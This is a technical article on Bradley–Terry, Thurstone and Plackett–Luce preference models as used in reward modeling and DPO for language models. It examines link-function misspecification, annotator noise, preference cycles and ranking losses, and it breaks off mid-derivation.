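# Misspecified link functions and noise models in Bradley–Terry reward modeling for language models

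## How pairwise judgments become reward scores

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that gives each item a hidden score and makes the probability that a judge picks one item over another a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the model and lists uses that range from journal citations to wine tasting.

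Language model developers use the same formula to turn human judgments of text into numbers that a training algorithm can maximize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score to any response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgments. Both methods usually assume that the logistic curve describes how people choose. That assumption may be false, because annotators find some responses equally good, hesitate, make mistakes and disagree with one another.

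### One annotation task

About 40 contractors judged model output for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose a model writes two responses to it. Response A gives five practical steps, while response B has a warmer tone but only four ideas. The annotator compares the responses and marks the better one. The training record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

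Some projects ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Other projects ask annotators to grade how much better one response is than another. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most often discard the grade and keep only which response won.

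### From a noisy judgment to a probability

Let the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and let the annotator's impression of each be its score plus some random noise, $\varepsilon_A$ or $\varepsilon_B$. The annotator picks A when $r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B$, which is the same as

$$\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B .$$

On the left stands the difference between the two noise terms, on the right the score gap. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the noise difference falls below $t$, then

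$$P(A \succ B) = F(r_A - r_B).$$

Statisticians call this a random utility model. The function $F$, called the link function or link, is the curve that turns a score gap into the probability that the judge chooses A. (Textbooks on generalized linear models often use the name for the inverse of this curve.) The link is the distribution function of the noise difference (Kallus, 2025, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*), so a claim about the shape of the curve is also a claim about the noise.

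The Bradley–Terry model follows from one particular kind of noise. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. For each impression $t$ that response A might make, take the probability that B makes a weaker one, and average over $t$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-r_A)}\, e^{-e^{-(t-r_A)}}\, e^{-e^{-(t-r_B)}}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

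where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function; the substitution $s = e^{-t}$ solves the integral. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Read backwards, the formula makes the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal to the score gap. Gaussian noise would give the normal distribution function as the link, which is the Thurstone model, and the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings.

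If the judges' noise has scale $s$, the formula becomes $\sigma((r_A - r_B)/s)$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recovers Bradley–Terry from this more general form. In practice, the learned scores are already divided by $s$, so a gap of 1 between two scores equals the scale of the judges' noise.

The noise can be interpreted as variation between annotators or as randomness in each annotator's judgment. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each annotator answers deterministically but has a personal bias toward each response, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the task. They note that the same formula also follows if the judgment itself is random. A 70% probability of choosing A means that 70% of annotators prefer A under the first interpretation, and that a single annotator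 would pick A in 70% of repeated judgments under the second. Under either interpretation, the model requires the noise to have the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses.

### The reward-model loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that emits a single number, the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Developers choose the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this means minimizing the average of

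$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below. If many annotators judge the same pair and 70% of them choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A scores $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, above B, because at that gap the model predicts 70%. If all of them choose A, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always reduces it a little further.

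Only differences between scores enter the loss, so scores of 3 and 1 fit a comparison exactly as well as 103 and 101. Annotators nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by a separate constant, and the comparisons alone cannot establish whether a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. This does no harm to later training because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal language model. The InstructGPT team adopted the convention of shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

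Reward-model data are also unusually sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with the data from public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by the same formula. One leaderboard analysis had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward-model dataset typically compares each response once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The network can still score them because similar texts share weights, and it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

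### How DPO uses the same curve

DPO starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Training should raise the average reward without moving the policy too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

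KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

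$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the score gap between two responses:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Nothing so far depends on how annotators choose. **The logistic link enters at the next step**, where Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the optimal policy with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in training, and maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices:

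$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-probability ratio as the score. Replacing $\sigma$ with a different link $F$ would change the loss but none of the earlier lines.

The link also determines how far the policy should move from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios. To match a 73% choice probability, the policy must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Because responses run to hundreds of words and have tiny probabilities, a ratio this large is less strange than it looks.

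### Three ways the model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true choice probabilities. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry model cannot be misspecified, because a single reward gap can match any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Three responses have three pairwise probabilities but only two free gaps, since the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The triangle condition requires the values that the inverse link assigns to the choice probabilities to add up in this way for any three responses. Under the logistic link, those values are log-odds, so the odds multiply. If annotators choose A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, the model can fit only if they choose A over C at 6 to 1.

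The table gives invented probabilities for three responses to one prompt. Its last column shows the probability that A is preferred to C, as Bradley–Terry implies from the two preceding comparisons.

| What is wrong | A over B | B over C | A over C, true | A over C, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve is a straight line | 70% | 70% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Noise differs between pairs | 88.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 92.4% |
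| Annotators record 10% of choices in reverse | 82% | 82% | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| Preferences run in a cycle | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 80.0% |

**The curve has the wrong shape.** In the top row, each response has a single score and the noise is the same for every pair, but the link is a straight line, so each step down the ranking adds 20 percentage points to the win probability. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons predicts 72.5% for the neighboring pairs instead of 70%, and 87.5% for A against C instead of 90%. More data will not remove these errors, but the fitted model still ranks A above B and B above C.

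**The noise differs between pairs, or the labels are corrupted.** In the second row, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, so the gap is the same for A and B as for B and C. Perhaps A and B differ in a date that the annotator can check, so the noise is small (scale 0.5), while B and C differ in tone over several paragraphs, so the noise is large (scale 2). The noise for A against C falls in between (scale 1). Annotators then choose A over B exactly as often as A over C, even though they prefer B to C. Changing the link does not help, because any strictly increasing link would give A a higher probability against C than against B.

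Corrupted labels are recorded choices that differ from what the judge preferred, because the judge slipped or answered at random. In the third row, the intended probabilities obey Bradley–Terry, at 90% for each neighboring pair and 98.8% for A against C, but annotators record the opposite of their intended choice 10% of the time. This percentage is the flip rate. It turns an intended probability $p$ into a recorded one of $0.1 + 0.8p$, which stays between 10% and 90% however good one response is. A constant flip rate is hard to distinguish from a wrongly shaped curve because it flattens the logistic link. The distinction still matters to a developer who wants to train on what annotators meant, since the flattening can then be treated as an error and corrected. If the flip rate varies from pair to pair, no single curve fits the recorded choices.

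Majority preferences can form a cycle, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% preference for every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as the standard example of such a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes these cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, such as accuracy in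 one and tone in the next.

### One label per pair

All of these failures concern choice probabilities, which most reward-model datasets don't contain because they hold only one label per pair. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per comparison, so it had to discard most of one dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) starts from MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, and keeps one at random to imitate ordinary data collection. Corpora that preserve several annotators' labels are scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), and some of the substitutes use no human annotators. For one of its four datasets, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the votes of ten reward models as the differing preferences.

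A single label is one draw from an unknown probability. If annotators split 55 to 45 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another, the most likely label for both is still "A chosen". Agreement rates recover only part of the missing information. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate is consistent with a choice probability of about 84% on every pair, but also with annotators being unanimous on 45% of pairs and choosing either response with equal probability on the rest. Disagreement can be much higher, as in the corpus that *Whose Gold?* analyzes, where the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. An even split also has several possible explanations, since annotators may find the responses equally good, answer carelessly, or belong to two groups with firm, opposite views.

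A reward model trained on one label per pair therefore estimates probabilities by pooling pairs that the network treats as similar and using the assumed link to convert score gaps into frequencies. Such data can also rarely reveal violations of the triangle condition, because a dataset that compares each response only once contains no triangles.

Researchers have responded to misspecification in four ways. Some keep the logistic model, arguing that a reward model mainly has to rank responses correctly, which Sun and colleagues show is what Bradley–Terry training aims at. Others expand the set of answers to include ties, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), or strength of preference, as in *ResponseRank*. A third group models label noise explicitly, keeping a link function for the annotator's intended choice and adding a probability that the recorded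 choice is wrong. A fourth group leaves the link function unspecified. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) learns it from the data along with the scores, and Kallus trains the policy without assuming a particular link function.

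## Thurstone and Plackett–Luce as alternatives to Bradley–Terry

Two related models help show which parts of Bradley–Terry come from its assumption about noise. Thurstone's 1927 model assumes the judge's noise is Gaussian rather than Gumbel. The Plackett–Luce model keeps the Gumbel noise and extends the formula from pairs to rankings of any length.

### Thurstone's Gaussian model

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People who compare the same two specimens several times do not always choose the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next. He gave each specimen a score, which is the center of its fluctuations, and a standard deviation, which is large for specimens that are hard to judge.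 For two responses A and B, the model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The denominator is the standard deviation of the noise difference.

Thurstone considered two sources of correlation. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes $\rho$ positive, or an unusually fine specimen may make the other look worse, which makes $\rho$ negative. If both standard deviations are 1, a score gap of 1 gives a choice probability of 76% when $\rho = 0$, 87% when $\rho = 0.6$ and 71% when $\rho = -0.6$.

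The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair may have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. If $\rho$ is the same for all pairs, $n$ items have $2n-1$ unknowns and $n(n-1)/2$ observed proportions, so the smallest solvable set has five items. Setting $\rho$ to zero reduces the minimum to four. Case V also makes all the standard deviations equal, and is what most writers now mean by the Thurstone model. Like Bradley–Terry, it has a single link function, here $\Phi$, and one score per item. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with slightly unequal standard deviations to be more useful.

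In Case V, having the same correlation between every pair of noise terms makes no difference. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows this for a positive correlation by splitting each item's noise term into a part shared by all items and a part specific to that item. The shared part cancels in every comparison, leaving independent noise on a smaller scale.

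Thurstone's model began as an account of one judge making repeated judgments. To apply it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions follow a normal distribution across the group. He thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Two camps of annotators with firm, opposite views would be such a split, and the distribution of their combined impressions would have two peaks, whereas Gaussian and Gumbel noise each have only one.

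### How far the logistic and probit links differ

Two choice probabilities along a chain determine the third under either link. If annotators choose A over B with probability $p$ and B over C with probability $q$, Yellott gives the predictions for A over C as

$$\text{logistic: } \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}, \qquad \text{probit: } \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Yellott also considers a third link, the Laplace distribution function, which follows from exponential noise. When $p$ and $q$ are at least one half, this link predicts $1 - 2(1-p)(1-q)$. The table applies the three formulas to cases where $p = q$.

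| A over B, and B over C | A over C, Laplace | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.9998% |

The logistic and probit predictions are almost the same for close comparisons. If A is preferred to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, their predictions for A against C differ by 1.1 percentage points. Even with both 75% rates known exactly, it would take about 2,800 judgments of A against C to make that difference twice its standard error. According to Yellott, a table Luce published in 1959 showed how closely the two models agree on pairs, and all three links fitted a large set of paired comparisons from 1969 very well. These results support the view that the choice of link hardly matters in practice.

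The logistic and probit links differ in the tails. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C beats A once in 82 comparisons under the logistic link and once in 193 under the probit. If both rates are 99%, the figures are once in about 9,800 and once in about 610,000. Large upsets are much rarer under Gaussian noise, so a recorded one is much stronger evidence against the current scores than under the logistic link.

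The choice between logistic and probit loss affects training when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. As this score gap grows, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the gap approaches 1, while the gradient of the probit loss, $-\log\Phi$, keeps growing roughly in proportion to the gap. An accidental labeling error on an easy pair therefore disturbs a probit reward model more than a logistic one.

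### Responses that are hard to judge

Unequal standard deviations matter even for close comparisons. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, from the same year, considers three handwriting specimens, each better but more ambiguous than the last. Suppose their standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and the gap between each specimen and the next equals the standard deviation of the lower one. The gaps are then 1 and 1.5, yet judges would prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons. A model with equal variances would therefore treat the gaps as equal.

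No link with constant noise can fit a second example. Specimens B and C have the same score, and both are better than A, but C is much harder to judge than the other two. Judges split evenly between B and C. Thurstone expected them to choose B over A perhaps 90% or 95% of the time, and C over A only 70% or 80%. With a score gap of 2 between A and the other two, and standard deviations of 1 for A and B and 3 for C, a Gaussian noise model gives 92% and 74%.

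This example violates a property that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If C beats B at least half the time, and B beats A 92% of the time, then C must beat A at least 92% of the time. Every model with one score per response and one increasing link has this property. Thurstone's model with unequal variances does not, but it still rules out cycles, because in any pair the response with the higher score wins more than half of the comparisons.

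Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to bring unequal variances into reward modeling. One function, $R$, scores a response, and a second function, $V$, estimates how hard the response is to evaluate. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)}{\sqrt{\big(V(x,y_c)^2 + V(x,y_r)^2\big)/2}}\right).$$

The link is still logistic, and only the rule for combining the two variances comes from the Gaussian model. Setting every $V$ to 1 restores the usual reward-model loss. Sun justifies the extra function by arguing that preference datasets mix prompts from many domains, some of them intrinsically harder to evaluate, so using a single noise scale is like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

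Sun proposes the loss without experimental support, and the data make it hard to fit. The probability of each choice depends only on the ratio of the score gap to the noise, so the network can make a recorded choice more probable by either widening the gap or shrinking $V$. Thurstone's method separates the two by using repeated judgments of every pair among at least four specimens. Reward-model datasets rarely contain such repeats, so any estimate of $V$ depends on how the network generalizes from other pairs.

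### Plackett–Luce and Luce's choice axiom

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of $K$ responses as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r_l}} .$$

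Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a family of distributions over the orderings of $n$ objects with up to $n!-1$ parameters. The model now called Plackett–Luce needs only one score per object. Luce contributed the rule for a single choice, in which each item in a set wins with probability proportional to its weight, here $e^{r}$ for an item with score $r$. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that Bradley–Terry is this rule applied to a set of two items.

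Suppose responses A, B and C have weights 6, 2 and 1, which give odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. The annotator puts A first with probability 6/9 and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 44.4%. The rankings A, C, B and C, A, B have probabilities of 22.2% and 8.3%. These are the three rankings with A ahead of B, and their probabilities sum to exactly 75% before rounding, as Bradley–Terry requires. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting the results produces the same distribution. Independent Gaussian noise also defines a distribution over rankings, but computing the probabilities generally requires numerical integration once there are more than a few responses. This makes a Thurstone ranking likelihood much less convenient to train with.

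Luce's rule is equivalent to assuming that the odds of choosing one item over another do not change when other items are added to or removed from the set. This assumption, known as Luce's choice axiom, is a probabilistic form of what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The standard counterexample is a traveler who can go by car, red bus or blue bus. The same problem arises in the annotation task if two responses to the career prompt contain the same five steps in slightly different words, a third takes a different approach, and all three are equally good. Plackett–Luce assigns each response a one-third chance of coming first. But an annotator who likes the five steps will like them in either wording, so the choice is effectively between two approaches, and the third response should come first nearly half the time.

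Correlated Gaussian noise can represent this. Let all three impressions have the same variance, and let only the two similar responses have correlated noise. The different response then comes first with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

which is 33% for a correlation of 0, 45% for 0.9 and 48% for 0.99. In every one of these cases, each response beats each other response exactly 50% of the time in a direct comparison. Pairwise data contain no trace of the difference.

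### What Yellott proved

Gumbel noise produces the Bradley–Terry model, but so do other noise distributions. Yellott considers random utility models with independent and identically distributed noise, and asks which noise distributions reproduce Luce's axiom. For pairs, the difference between the two noise terms must be logistic, and several distributions satisfy this condition. The simplest alternative to the Gumbel distribution is its mirror image, which has its long tail on the low-utility side. Yellott also cites a distribution with a much more complicated formula.

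**Choices among three items remove the ambiguity.** Yellott's theorem states that, for experiments that include both pairs and three-way choices, a model of this kind is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if its noise is Gumbel. For items A, B and C with weights 6, 2 and 1, Gumbel noise and reversed Gumbel noise give the same choice probabilities on all three pairs. In a three-way choice, the annotator picks A, B and C with probabilities of 66.7%, 22.2% and 11.1% under Gumbel noise, and 70.7%, 21.7% and 7.6% under reversed Gumbel noise.

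The third item helps because a three-way choice depends on two noise differences. A wins if $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_C - \varepsilon_A$ are both small enough, and the two differences share the term $\varepsilon_A$. Their joint distribution contains information about the individual noise terms that neither difference's distribution contains alone.

Gaussian noise is an exception among the common cases because a perfect probit fit to all pairs would identify it. If the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, each term must be normal too. Yellott conjectured that three-way choices would identify any noise distribution up to location and scale, but later refuted this by finding two different distributions that give the same choice probabilities in every three-item experiment. The counterexample does not affect the Gumbel result.

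The theorem depends on independence. Adding the same random quantity to every impression changes no choice, so if the noise can be correlated, many distributions fit any given set of choices equally well. Yellott's second route to the Gumbel distribution also relies heavily on independence. If someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and then among $k$ identical cups of each, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. When the noise is independent for every cup, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. The best of $k$ Gumbel draws is another Gumbel draw shifted upward by $\log k$, and the shift is equal for all three drinks. But if identical cups make identical impressions, the extra cups don't affect the probability under any noise distribution.

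Pairwise comparisons are therefore weaker evidence for the axiom than three-way choices. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) observes that the classical derivations use the choice axiom when every choice set is available and a product rule when only pairs are. The product rule is the triangle condition written in odds. Pairwise votes, including those on public chatbot leaderboards, can refute the axiom by violating the product rule, but votes that satisfy the rule do not show that the axiom holds for larger sets.

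Even with complete rankings, the direction in which annotators work matters, since some may start by picking the best response and others by discarding the worst. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, discusses a theorem by Block and Marschak: if Luce's axiom governs both procedures, they can give the same ranking probabilities only when the annotator is indifferent among all the items. With weights of 6, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C, the ranking B, A, C has a probability of 19% when the annotator works from the top and 15% when the annotator works from the bottom. Yellott's computer search found that the discrepancy for three items never exceeds 5 percentage points, which is too small to detect easily in an experiment. Symmetric noise, such as Gaussian noise, avoids the problem.

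### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers who collect rankings can fit them in two ways. The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs and averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The other way is to use the logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r_l}} .$$

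The pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments. If three responses have weights of 6, 2 and 1, independent comparisons of the three pairs would form a cycle 14% of the time, whereas a ranking never contains a cycle. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling the pairs into one large dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

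If Plackett–Luce is correct, the dependence between pairs from the same ranking does not bias the estimated scores. Each pair still follows Bradley–Terry, so the true score gaps minimize the expected loss for every pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that, under Plackett–Luce with a reward linear in known features, fitting the pairs and fitting the full ranking both converge to the true reward, and that fitting the full ranking is asymptotically more efficient.

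For equally good responses with a separate score for each, the size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. The information in one ranking about the scores, up to a common factor, is

$$\text{ranking likelihood: } \frac{K - H_K}{K-1}, \qquad \text{pairs: } \frac{3K}{4(K+1)},$$

where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. The pairwise method has 96% of the efficiency of the ranking likelihood for three responses, 94% for four and 88% for nine. A developer with rankings of nine would need about 14% more of them to reach the same precision from pairs. The larger danger lies in the error bars. Anyone who treated the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent judgments would understate the variance of the scores by a factor of 3.3.

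**The ranking likelihood relies more heavily on Luce's axiom.** The pairwise method requires the logistic link to hold for each pair, while the ranking likelihood also requires the axiom to hold at every stage of the ranking. In the earlier example with two similar responses and a different one, if annotators' impressions of the similar pair move together perfectly and a coin flip orders them, the different response comes first in half the rankings, last in the other half, and never in the middle.

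Every pair still splits evenly, so the pairwise method correctly gives all three responses the same score. The ranking likelihood gives the different response a score 0.25 lower than the others, which implies that annotators prefer each similar response to it 56% of the time. The error comes from the second stage. Whenever the different response does not come first, it also loses the next comparison, and this loss is counted as new evidence against it. If annotators recorded only their first choice among the three, the error would reverse, and the different response would score 0.69 higher than the others.

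This is an extreme case, but the conditions behind it are common, since developers usually sample the responses in a ranking from one model or a few related ones. The pairwise method also relies on an assumption that may fail. It assumes that the order of two responses within a ranking matches the choice an annotator would make if shown only those two, but annotators ranking several responses may notice contrasts that they would not notice in a single pair.

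### DPO with rankings

DPO extends to rankings with almost no change, as Rafailov and colleagues show in an appendix to their paper. The reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor at each stage of the Plackett–Luce formula, so it cancels just as it does for pairs. Writing

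$$s_j = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)},$$

the loss for one ranking is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{s_l}} .$$

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With more, each stage raises the probability of the response the annotator picked and lowers the probabilities of the other remaining responses, especially those with the highest current $s$. The lowest-ranked response appears in the denominator of every stage and never in a numerator.

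A Thurstone version of DPO for pairs only requires replacing $\sigma$ with $\Phi$. For rankings, the integrals over Gaussian noise return.

The small $\beta$ greatly magnifies errors in the scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, the spurious gap of 0.25 from the full rankings would reduce a sufficiently flexible policy's odds of producing the different response rather than either similar one to about one-twelfth of the reference model's. Training on first choices alone would instead multiply those odds by 1,024. Ordinary DPO on the pairs would leave them unchanged, which is correct for three responses that annotators like equally.

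## The case for keeping the Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the Bradley–Terry model the predominant approach to learning from comparisons and observe that standard practice assumes the data follow it. A developer can defend this practice without believing that people's choices follow an exactly logistic curve. It would be enough if other curves fitted the data no better, or if a model fitted with the wrong curve still ranked the responses correctly.

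### Different links often fit equally well

Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, built a family of models that runs from Bradley–Terry to Thurstone. The idea comes from games in which players score points. Responses A and B collect points at random moments, A at rate $a$ and B at rate $b$, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. With $p = a/(a+b)$, A wins with probability

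$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \binom{r-1+k}{k}\, p^r (1-p)^k .$$

For $r = 1$ this is $p$, the Bradley–Terry probability with scores $\log a$ and $\log b$. As $r$ grows, the link approaches the normal distribution function. An annotator who decides on the first point they notice in favor of either response would follow the logistic curve, while one who waits for many points would come close to the probit.

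Models in this family make similar predictions. For the earlier chain of two 75% preferences, the model with $r = 2$ predicts 90.5% for A over C, which lies between the logistic and probit predictions.

Stern returned to the subject in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that each choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Glickman (1993), in *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, summarizes the answer by saying that the choice among the popular models is somewhat arbitrary because they tend to fit paired-comparison data "equally well or poorly". Hamilton and colleagues agree that logistic and probit fits are usually very similar, citing Stern's paper and one from 1967. The fits are similar partly because the scores stretch or shrink to match the observed frequencies when a developer replaces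 one link with another. The links can therefore differ only in how the probabilities combine along a chain of comparisons.

Psychological theory does not settle the choice between the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models either. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, it is approximately Gaussian, which gives the Thurstone model, but if it is the strongest of them, it has an extreme-value distribution such as the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry.

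The main weakness of this argument is that all the compared models may fit badly, as the words "or poorly" in Glickman's summary imply. They all give each response one score and use the same noise for every pair, so none can represent cyclic preferences or a response that is unusually hard to judge. They also all make the better response almost certain to win once the score gap is large enough, whereas a 10% flip rate produces a curve that levels off at 90%. Similar fits from the logistic and the probit are therefore no evidence against such a curve. The models may also be distinguishable with more data, since a chatbot leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons could reveal a difference of even one percentage point.

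### When a wrong link preserves the order

A bolder defense is that the fitted scores still get something right even if the link is wrong. At the maximum of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins, a property Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion.

Suppose that judges compare every pair of responses equally often, and that their true choice probabilities are $F(r_i - r_j)$. The link $F$ can be any curve that is strictly increasing and symmetric, meaning that $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$. Let $s_i$ be the fitted Bradley–Terry scores. With unlimited data, the criterion becomes

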